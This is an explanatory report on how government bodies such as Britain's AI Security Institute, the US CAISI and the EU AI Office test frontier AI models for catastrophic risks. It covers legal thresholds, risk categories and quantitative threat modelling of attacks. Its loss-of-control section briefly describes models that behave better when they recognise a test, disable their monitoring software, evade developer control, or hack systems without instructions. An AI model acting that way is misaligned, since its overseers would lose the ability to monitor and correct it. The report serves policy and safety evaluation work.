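# The catastrophic scenarios that governments test frontier AI models for

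## The government bodies that test AI models before release

Several governments test the most capable AI models to learn whether the models could help cause a catastrophe, such as a biological or chemical attack, a crippling cyberattack, or damage by an AI system that its operators no longer control. Some of this testing happens before a model's public release. The United Kingdom and the United States both set up testing bodies in November 2023, and both bodies need a company's consent to test its models.

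A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, explain a chemical reaction and draft a letter, so its developer's intentions are a poor guide to how people could misuse it. Testers have to guess which new models will be at the frontier before anyone has measured them. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in October 2024, describes a rough way to do this based on how much computation went into training, since more computation has tended to produce more capable models. The institute concedes that this method could miss other systems that pose a risk.

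Many of these models now work as agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out tasks of many steps on their own. A model's safeguards restrict users' access to its dangerous capabilities. These are the refusals it learnt in training, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and checks on who holds an account. A model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it, so testers need to know both what the model can do without its safeguards and how hard they are to get past.

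In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests a model before the developer releases it. Developers also test their own models, many under published safety policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such policies, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published one. The developer knows its model better than any outsider and has longer to test it, but it also has a product to sell. An outside tester can check the developer's claims without that conflict of interest, and a government tester may know things about hostile states and terrorist groups that no company knows.

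The AI Security Institute sees reason to test a model again after release when its developer updates it or connects it to new tools, or when outsiders find new ways to draw out its abilities or defeat its safeguards. If a developer never offered its model for testing beforehand, a government can only test it after release. The drawback of testing after release is that the model is already in use. If the developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can then copy), nobody can recall them.

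### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British body began around the time of the first international summit on AI safety, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), issued a few days before the summit, named misuse, loss of control and harms to society as the summit's concerns, and encouraged leading companies to publish their safety policies beforehand. The body, then called the AI Safety Institute, says it began building its testing team in November 2023. It had begun pre-deployment tests by February 2024, according to the list of posts in its *Updates on AISI's work*, and had tested sixteen models by the end of its first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. It changed its name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and kept the abbreviation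 AISI.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has over 100 technical staff and says it has priority access to top models. Its website lists it under the science and technology ministry, but its page on the government's central website lists it under the Cabinet Office.

AISI can request anything from a developer but has no power to compel it. It is not a regulator, as the trade association techUK (2024) noted, and developers decide whether to release their models. AISI has also declined to act as a certifier. In its 2024 account, it called the science "too nascent" for independent tests to give confident assurance that a system is safe. A change in the law seemed close at the time, and an MLex headline referred to future "statutory powers". In September 2025, however, the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* still described its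 work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

The voluntary nature of the testing drew criticism from the start. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported in 2024 that AISI would not say publicly which companies' models it had tested for its first published results. It also reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, questioned both the voluntary arrangement and the heavy reliance on model testing. The complaint about secrecy has lost some force, since AISI now publishes results for named models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The objection to voluntary testing still applies, because a developer can decline to submit its model for testing before release.

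### CAISI and the American agencies around it

The US AI Safety Institute also began in November 2023, under an executive order from President Biden. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for measurement and technical standards. Its first agreements with developers, signed in August 2024, were with Anthropic and OpenAI.

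In April 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, model access and staff. They published their first joint pre-deployment evaluation, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November 2024, and a second, of OpenAI's o1, on 18 December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* notes that OpenAI had released o1 on 5 December, so the public could use the model for nearly two weeks before the findings were available. "Pre-deployment" refers only to when the testing took place. The joint report, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), opens with a disclaimer and a section on the limits of its results, before describing its methods.

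The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* described the change as a turn away from restraining the industry and towards competitiveness and foreign threats. The institute's testing work changed less than the new name suggests. CAISI kept responsibility for making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating capabilities that could endanger national security, and it was also told to examine foreign models for hidden vulnerabilities. Its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, shows that it has since been renamed again, though most of its published work carries the older name.

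On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, renegotiated to fit the new administration's priorities, remained in place, bringing its partners to five. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not yet been released. The agreements cover assessment both before and after release, and NIST does not say how many of the evaluations were of each kind. The total is therefore a poor guide to how often the US government sees a model before the public does.

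CAISI does this on a small budget. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). Its leadership has also changed repeatedly. One director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, without a public explanation, according to Collins (2026) in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*. The head of NIST has been acting director since. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could influence its findings, while others think the closer tie might bring it more money and attention.

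The same report's claim that CAISI has stopped publishing its research is too broad. In August, members of Congress asked about the disappearance of its reports on how particular models performed, but other work still comes out. In October, the company Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks that it had produced with the centre, as described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In late November, the centre released draft guidance for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the administration's term for AI, and uplift means how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the tools they already had. The guidance is useful to other testers but doesn't show outsiders whether a given model passed.

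CAISI leads the unclassified evaluations and works with agencies that hold classified information: the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and the intelligence services. Experts from across government advise it through the TRAINS Taskforce, and government evaluators from outside CAISI may take part in the tests. The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which matters because some questions about a model are secret. Judging whether an answer about a weapon is correct, for example, requires someone who knows the correct answer and has permission to discuss it.

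Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, questioned to the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the largest companies are also building their own evaluation systems and hiring private evaluators. A good private firm might do as well as a government agency at ordinary measurements of skill, but it would need the government's help to bring classified knowledge of weapons and adversaries to the test.

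### The EU AI Office and the international network

Unlike the UK and the US, the European Union legally requires developers to comply with its requests. The European Commission set up the EU AI Office in early 2024 to apply the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly frontier models, to evaluate those models and reduce the risks they find. The Office can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough, or if the Office needs to investigate a serious risk, it can require access to the model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts. Developers that refuse access can be fined.

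These powers are stronger than AISI's or CAISI's, but they serve a different purpose. The Act does not make a developer wait for a government test before it releases a model. The company must do the testing before release, and the Office supervises. AISI may well see a model before the Office does, even though AISI can only ask for access and the Office can require it.

The institutes also share a forum, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which governments founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The network has no right of access to any developer's model. Its members compare methods and have run joint tests, including one on agents in 2025. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation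 best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members completed their first shared guidance in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul. The guidance covers how to choose a test, how to draw out a model's best performance, and how to keep results comparable between testers. Comparability matters because two institutes that give the same model different tools or different amounts of time can reach different conclusions about it.

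### What testers receive and what they lack

Testers usually access an unreleased model through a connection to the developer's computers, sending it questions or tasks and receiving its output. In its 2024 account, AISI said it wants both the version the developer plans to release and a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch other safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a particular subject. Finally, it asks to talk with the company's own testers and see their results.

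Testing the helpful-only model shows roughly what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed completely, while testing the release version shows how well the safeguards work. If the release version refuses a dangerous request, a tester without the helpful-only model cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. American testers often get similar access. NIST says that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

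AISI's list of needs does not include the model's weights or its training data. A tester who had the weights could study the model's internal workings and test exactly the same model again a year later. Access to the training data would let testers check whether it contained the test questions, in which case a high score might reflect memory more than skill. Developers guard both closely as commercial secrets, and they also protect the weights because anyone who stole a copy would have the whole model.

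Testing bodies are also short of time. The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that a first round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including checking and reporting. The most thorough work, in which specialists probe the model by hand or volunteers attempt tasks with its help, can take several weeks. A company close to a launch may not want to wait that long. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier version of the model, which would be available sooner. The results would hold for the released model only if the two versions were similar enough, and AISI says that how to define that similarity is an open scientific question.

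Testing also requires secrecy on both sides. Because the developer is sharing an unreleased product, AISI gives every major company and every pre-deployment exercise a code name and limits access to staff on a named list. To protect its questions, AISI asks the developer to guarantee that it will not log what testers type, since a company that knew them could train its next model to do well on them, on purpose or by accident.

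## How governments choose which catastrophes to test for

A government body that has a week or two for a first round of tests can examine only a few of the harms a general-purpose model might contribute to. It needs some idea of how large a harm must be to count as a catastrophe, and a way to tell which dangers it can test for. Two American states have set exact thresholds for the size of the harm, in laws that regulate developers but do not order government tests.

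### What the law counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, makes the largest developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by working on, using or releasing a frontier model, will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

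This wording treats weapons and hacking differently. A model that guides a terrorist through making a weapon falls within the definition even though the terrorist makes every decision. But a model that helps a hacker who stays in charge of the attack seems to fall outside it, because the clause on cyberattacks applies only where no human is meaningfully supervising. A government that wants to protect its hospitals and power grid has reason to test for both supervised and unsupervised cyberattacks.

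California also excludes the risk from information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. If other AI models counted as sources, each developer could excuse its model by pointing to a rival's. With this exclusion, the legal question becomes what a model adds beyond textbooks and search engines.

The 50-person threshold is arbitrary. An earlier draft of SB 53 set it at more than 100 people, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's figures, according to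 the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York changed its number to match California's, so the states' agreement is not independent evidence that the number is right.

Law firms differ slightly on how closely New York's definition of catastrophic risk matches California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two as the same, but according to Wiley's summary, New York counts a model's evasion of control only if it happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". If the statute uses that wording, the clause is circular because it relies on the term it is meant to define.

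The phrase "single incident" matters more than the exact figure. Three separate attacks that each killed 40 people would not meet the threshold, but one chemical release that seriously injured 51 would, putting it in the same legal class as a pandemic. California has told its Department of Technology to review some of the law's definitions every year, including that of a frontier model but not that of catastrophic risk.

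The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" without setting a threshold for deaths or financial losses. A systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of businesses that build on the model. *Recital 110*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, lists examples that include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of false or discriminatory content.

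Many of the harms that Europe counts as systemic therefore could not qualify as catastrophic under California's definition. For example, a model that slowly distorted elections across a continent might kill nobody and damage no property. The European definition can cover such a case, but it gives developers and testers little help in deciding when a harm is large enough to qualify.

### Four criteria for a scenario

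A threshold of 50 deaths does not tell a tester where to look. Meta, which develops its own frontier models, has published the criteria by which it chooses. In its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta (2025) included only risks that meet all four of these conditions:

- Plausible: it is possible to identify a chain of causes leading to the outcome, and to define at least one scenario along that chain that testers can simulate.
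- Catastrophic: the outcome would have large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects.
- Net new: nobody can currently bring about the outcome as described (at that scale, with that kind of attacker, or for that cost) with existing tools and resources.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the catastrophic effects come at once, or become inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Skilled specialists can already make some chemical and biological weapons, so a scenario in which a model merely helps them do so would fail the "net new" condition. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the 2025 document, includes such weapons by specifying that the attacker is a small group with low or moderate skill that becomes able to complete complex laboratory work. For hacking, the new element is cost or speed. In one of the company's scenarios, a model finds and exploits flaws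 in popular software that human experts would need a month or more to find, and does so far more cheaply than is possible today.

Meta kept the four criteria in the newer framework but changed the baseline for "net new" to what an attacker could do with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. Under the older wording, existing tools could include AI models already on the market, so each release would have made the next one look less dangerous. The revision closes the same loophole as California's proviso about other AI models.

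The plausibility condition is more questionable because it does not separate whether a danger is real from whether anyone can simulate it. Under this wording, a serious danger would stay off the list until somebody found a way to simulate it. That may be a sensible rule for a company deciding whether to release a particular model, but a government that adopted it would also need staff to study the dangers left out.

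Governments are not required to follow these criteria, but most of their choices so far fit them. Other developers reason similarly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, looks for large-scale harm, a credible pathway to it, and effects that could be instantaneous or irreversible (*FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds*, 2025).

### Which categories each body covers

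Five public lists show where governments have directed attention, though the lists serve different purposes. The research agenda of AISI, the British institute, covers chemical, biological and cyber misuse, autonomous systems, AI's influence over people, crime and the resilience of society. CAISI's list comes from a June 2025 statement in which the Commerce Department told the renamed centre to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce brought American agencies together in November 2024 to test models in their own fields, which include critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities as well as the categories in the table below.

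The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires every signatory with a frontier model to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

The newest list of risks is in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed at the end of September 2026. The Accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It commits the companies to monitor their models in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and to ensure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways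 (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). It provides for outside evaluators but names no government auditor and no common testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The Accord therefore does not commit any government body to test for the risks it lists.

| Category | AISI research agenda | CAISI remit (2025) | TRAINS Taskforce (2024) | EU Code of Practice (2025) | White House Accord (2026) |
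|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological | Not named | Not named | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Cyber | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Not named | Not named | Yes | In part: unintended hacking |
| Manipulation | Yes | Only foreign influence through adversaries' models | Not named | Yes | Not named |

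American testing may cover scenarios that the American columns leave blank. CAISI's remit and the taskforce's announcement both give their categories as examples, introduced by "such as", and the Accord uses "areas like". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) also reported in August that the government was not publishing its rules for frontier models.

Biology, chemistry and cyber appear in every column. Governments were defending against germ warfare, nerve agents and hackers long before language models existed, so they already have the experts and classified knowledge that realistic tests require. Meta says that identifying new scenarios for some types of catastrophic risk will require working with government officials. The method is threat modelling, which means working out who might cause a harm and by what steps. The Frontier Model Forum notes that it came to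 AI from cybersecurity and national security.

Governments' existing expertise explains why these categories are the easiest to test, but it doesn't show that they are the most likely to produce a disaster. A government that tested only where it had experts would keep confirming the importance of the dangers it already understood. There are other strong reasons to prioritize biology and cyber, since an epidemic can spread far beyond where it starts and a single software flaw can exist on millions of machines. Still, they top every list partly because governments already had staff who understood them.

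Nuclear weapons look like an exception, because three of the five lists leave them out even though states guard nuclear knowledge more closely than any other. The American list probably omits them because another agency handles that testing. Under President Biden, the Department of Energy, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, had already used its own facilities to test models for nuclear security risks, according to a White House fact sheet. A civilian measurement centre has little to add to that work.

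The lists differ most clearly on loss of control. Britain and the EU list it as a separate subject, while the American federal position has moved back and forth. In a memorandum quoted in Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse*, the Biden White House told the US institute to test whether models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", alongside cyber and weapons tests. The 2025 remit included nothing similar. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, meaning making models act on human values, towards AI security. That shift continued in a June 2026 executive order with a benchmark for cyber capability alone. The Accord then brought back part of the subject by covering models that hack systems without instructions, and so act outside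 their operators' control. It also asks companies to monitor their models' "alignment", meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what people intend. California and New York are more explicit than the federal government, because both states list evasion of control in their definitions of catastrophic risk.

### Manipulation as a border case

The EU Code's fourth risk is the use of AI to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions. This risk is hard to judge by Meta's criteria. Testers can simulate it by having volunteers talk to a model and measuring whether they change their minds, but whether the outcome is catastrophic depends on what people do next. Governments, parties and advertisers already run mass persuasion campaigns, so AI would add something new only if it made them cheaper, larger or more effective. The damage would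 also probably build up over months, and voters can sometimes correct a mistake.

The AI Security Institute has measured persuasion anyway, and published large-scale experiments in *Science* on what makes conversational AI persuasive. Such experiments can show how far a conversation moves opinion, but showing that this could lead to a national catastrophe requires a separate argument about how many people a campaign would reach and how long the effect would last.

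European law can treat manipulation as a systemic risk because its definition of the term covers harm to society and its recital mentions democratic processes. California's definition does not obviously cover manipulation, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the law's focus with "more immediate" problems such as misinformation. An American agency that tested political persuasion would also risk accusations of policing speech, which may be why CAISI's remit on this subject covers only influence by foreign adversaries.

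Manipulation is easier to add to a list of catastrophes when its victims lose money. Meta includes mass fraud among its cybersecurity outcomes, in which a model could automate choosing victims, slowly winning their trust and moving the stolen funds. Such fraud may take much the same persuasive skill as a political campaign, but an assessor can add up the losses it causes.

### Is loss of control too speculative to test for?

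People who doubt that governments should test for loss of control reasonably object that the harm is poorly defined. With a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid, a tester can study earlier cases and ask specialists where an attacker would get stuck. Nobody has seen an AI system permanently escape human control, and Meta acknowledges that many of the harms that might follow "may not be reasonably foreseeable". Without a clear account of the harm, a test can produce results that nobody knows how to interpret. It also occupies staff who could be testing for attacks that people are already attempting.

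Meta took a similar view in its 2025 framework, which covered only cyber, chemical and biological risks. Meta said it wanted to avoid spreading its efforts across "a wide range of theoretical risks". Its newer framework adds loss of control under the same four criteria, although Meta still calls its threat modelling in this area "nascent".

The company made the category fit by asking whether particular means of control could fail, rather than trying to list the disasters an uncontrolled system might cause. These means are the developer's ability to understand a model before release and to monitor it in use. Testers can break these failures down into things they can observe, without first deciding what disaster would follow. For example, a model might do an AI researcher's job unaided, which could speed up development until testing fell behind. It might also recognise a test and behave better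 than it would elsewhere, or disable the software that monitors it.

The weak point in this approach is Meta's assumption that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if a system stopped performing as intended. Sceptics doubt this assumption. A model could evade a monitor, do something trivial and be shut down an hour later. Evidence that a control can fail indicates danger only when combined with some view of what the model could do next and how quickly people would notice.

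A better reason to test for risks before anyone has demonstrated them is that some harms may be impossible to undo. Aviation became safer partly because investigators learnt from crashes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI may not allow this, because some possible harms, including loss of control over autonomous systems, could be global or irreversible. If so, tests that waited for a demonstration would come too late to be useful.

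Recent events have also made the milder forms of the problem less speculative. In August 2026 Nolan noted that OpenAI had given details of how autonomous agents coordinated during an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that further hacks by AI agents had come to light. The Accord's clause on unintended hacking followed within two months. Such incidents give testers real behaviour to look for, which the sceptics had said was missing, but they do not establish that a system could permanently escape human control. The remaining uncertainty is a strong argument against precise casualty estimates but a much weaker one against running the tests.

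### Does a short list of sudden disasters miss gradual harm?

Critics of short lists can object that California's "single incident" and Meta's "instantaneous or irremediable" criteria both favour explosions, outbreaks and blackouts over harms that accumulate. Meta accepts that some catastrophic harms unfold gradually or can be partly remedied. It calls them serious but leaves them to processes outside its framework. If governments copied the criteria without building such processes, nobody would be responsible for slow catastrophes.

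One argument for a short list is that testing before release is most valuable for harms that cannot be corrected afterwards. If a model treats job applicants unfairly, researchers can study its decisions after release, and a regulator can order changes. A gradual harm also depends on how millions of people come to use a product, which a two-week laboratory test can hardly reproduce. Another argument is that a small institute that added ten new categories would do shallower work on the ones it already had. Meta makes a similar case for prioritising the most urgent outcomes.

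This defence works fairly well for harms such as bias, which people can observe while they are still small. It works less well when a slow harm becomes hard to reverse before anyone has measured it, as might happen if a country handed over essential decisions to AI systems and lost the staff who knew how to make them. Even then, a pre-deployment test is probably the wrong tool, because the danger comes from how institutions change over several years, and a government would learn more by tracking how those institutions use AI.

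Short lists can also miss sudden disasters, because they include only those that somebody has already thought of. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. The frameworks concentrated on predefined categories such as weapons and hacking. The study assessed only companies' written frameworks, so it does not show what their staff do in practice or how governments would score. However, government lists share much of the same content, and a test for whether a model helps with a known weapon will not reveal a different kind of danger.

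The EU Code deals most directly with dangers outside the list, because it requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four it specifies. Meta has taken a smaller step by naming some outcomes that need more research before it can measure them rigorously. Both measures require people to spend some time looking for unlisted dangers, though neither guarantees that anyone will find the next one in time.

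## Turning a catastrophe into something that can be measured

A category such as "cyber" or "biological" is too broad to test, so testers first have to specify the harm and who might cause it. Then they list the steps that person would have to complete and identify those where such people now fail and a model could help. For each of these steps, they choose a safe task to stand in for the real one and decide in advance what score would worry them. An early mistake can undermine the rest of the work. If testers choose a step that attackers already find easy, even a well-run test will reveal little about the danger.

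### From an outcome to a list of steps

CAISI, then the US AI Safety Institute, described the early part of this work in NIST's draft voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). It asked developers to draw up "threat profiles" before training a model. A threat profile lists who might misuse the model, the tasks they would have to complete in order, how the model could help with each task, and the harm that would result. One capability can need several profiles because, for example, a criminal gang and a hostile state would use a model that finds software flaws automatically in different ways.

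Defining a harm also means choosing a unit to measure it in. The nonprofit SaferAI measured all harm in US dollars when it modelled cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). This let the researchers compare a ransomware attack with the sabotage of a water plant. But deaths count only through their financial cost, and the researchers acknowledge that attacks on critical infrastructure can kill.

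The attacker's resources matter as much as their aims. For chemical and biological threats, NIST separates states, which may have teams of scientists and specialised facilities, from three kinds of non-state actor, namely an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Testers can then consider each attacker's laboratory experience, available time, access to materials and skill at using AI models. For hackers, SaferAI used a scale from the research organisation RAND that runs from OC1 (amateur attempts by hobbyists) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states).

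Combining every kind of attacker with every target and method produces too many scenarios to study. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) counts 560 combinations for cyberattacks alone. In the companion study, SaferAI cut these to nine, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by a state. It favoured attacks that had happened often, dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and kept only those where it expected AI to make a difference. In two pairs, the scenarios differ only in the size of the victim, to show whether AI helps the same attackers take on larger and better-defended targets.

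SaferAI admits that this method favours familiar attacks. Experts told its researchers that AI might produce new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving vehicles with an AI-driven worm. The researchers reply that such attacks probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. This answer is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, but less so for a government worried about catastrophes, which are rare and may have no close precedent.

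AISI helped to develop a different way of narrowing the list. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024), its joint paper with the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends starting with the scenarios that demand the least sophisticated abilities. A model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. The paper's main example is a person with no technical expertise who uses a model to find and exploit flaws in the computer systems of critical national infrastructure.

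The template is for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The simplest kind for AI is an inability argument, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as an argument that a model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. It therefore doesn't depend on refusals or filters.

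An inability argument covers only the attacks that someone has described. Goemans and colleagues therefore separate conventional cyberattacks, which testers can list and test, from novel ones, which they may be unable to foresee. The template relies on the developer to watch for novel attacks after release and to withdraw the model quickly if necessary. The researchers point out that the harm may come faster than anyone can respond, and that a company has strong reasons not to shut down its own product.

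### Finding the steps where attackers fail

Once testers have a scenario, they break it into steps. SaferAI started from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as gaining initial access, moving through a network and extracting data. The researchers included a tactic in a scenario only if failing at it would clearly make the whole attack fail. They kept the steps this general because a detailed map of one company's network would not represent other networks and would require more estimates than any group of experts could supply.

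How finely to divide an attack is a matter of judgement. Experts find a narrow step easier to estimate, and testers can match it to a particular test. But Murray and colleagues warn that dividing too finely can make the whole estimate worse. An expert can draw on their knowledge of past break-ins to estimate whether a state could break into a network. If several experts estimate five smaller steps instead, each may imagine a different break-in, and their combined answers may describe an attack that couldn't happen. A detailed list of steps also leaves out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a single estimate of the whole attack.

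The next step is to identify where the attacker would currently get stuck. NIST describes three kinds of barrier for chemical and biological weapons. Technical barriers include the practical knowledge scientists gain in the lab and rarely write down. Operational barriers include money, equipment, materials and the checks suppliers make on their customers. Motivational barriers include a belief that the project is too difficult and a fear of getting caught.

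A model could help most directly with technical barriers, by giving detailed guidance or working out why an experiment failed. It can't supply a laboratory, but it might suggest a method that needs less equipment. A model could also lower motivational barriers, which are easier to overlook. If it makes a complicated project seem manageable, or lets one person work alone, more people may try. A test of the model's scientific knowledge wouldn't detect this effect, because the model would be changing the number of attempts rather than the chance that each one succeeds.

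Measuring uplift also requires a baseline, and the baseline differs between attackers. A model that adds little to what a state's laboratories can already do might greatly help a small group that has always failed at one technical step. NIST tells developers to include existing tools, even earlier AI models, in the baseline. This measures only the danger that one more model adds, which leaves open the loophole that Meta closed in its own framework. SaferAI instead measured how much danger AI has added altogether, by comparing attackers with a world in which AI gave them no significant help.

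### The arithmetic of an attack

SaferAI combines the parts of a scenario by multiplication:

*expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that every step succeeds × damage per successful attack*

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 20 groups each attempt a certain attack five times a year, for a total of 100 attempts. The attack has four steps, with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. The probability that all four succeed is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, so about three attempts a year succeed. If each success causes $10 million of damage, the expected harm is $30 million a year.

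If a new model raises the chance of success at the third step from 0.3 to 0.9, the overall chance of success becomes 0.09 and expected harm triples to $90 million. If the model instead raises the chance at the first step from 0.5 to 0.9, the overall chance becomes 0.054 and expected harm rises only by a factor of 1.8, to $54 million. Help with the third step adds more harm because attackers were less likely to succeed at it before.

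Because no probability can exceed 1, help with a step that succeeds with probability *p* can multiply its chance of success by at most 1/*p*. Perfect help with the first step could at most double the harm, while perfect help with the third could multiply it by 3.3. For this reason, SaferAI did not ask experts to estimate AI's effect on steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time, where even perfect help would raise the harm by less than a fifth.

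If the model improves both the first and third steps to 0.9, expected harm rises 5.4 times, to $162 million. A government prepared to accept a fourfold rise might judge either improvement acceptable on its own. This is one reason Murray and colleagues object to judging each capability separately. But if a model made every step certain except the third, the attack would still fail 70% of the time. A step that a model cannot help with, such as obtaining a controlled material, limits how much its help with the other steps can raise expected harm.

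The other terms in the formula matter just as much. A model that doubled the number of attempts would double expected harm without making anyone more skilled. SaferAI therefore distinguishes between uplift in how often attacks succeed, how many attacks people launch, and how valuable or well defended the targets they can take on are. Most tests of models measure something close to uplift in how often attacks succeed.

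### When the multiplication misleads

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the chance that all of them succeed only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If testers multiply average success rates instead, their estimate can be badly wrong.

In another invented case, half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed only 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, and multiplying that over four steps gives 6.25%. But the skilled attackers complete all four steps about 66% of the time and the unskilled almost never do, so the true rate is about 33%. The simple product is too low by a factor of about five because anyone who passes the first step is probably skilled, and so will probably pass the second.

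Steps can also depend on each other in the opposite way. A noisy break-in might alert the victim and make every later step harder, so that multiplying the steps' separate probabilities gives too high a result. SaferAI dealt with much of this problem by asking its experts to estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one had succeeded. It did not model how an attack's chance of success affects the number of people who attempt it, although it notes that a more promising attack would probably attract more attackers.

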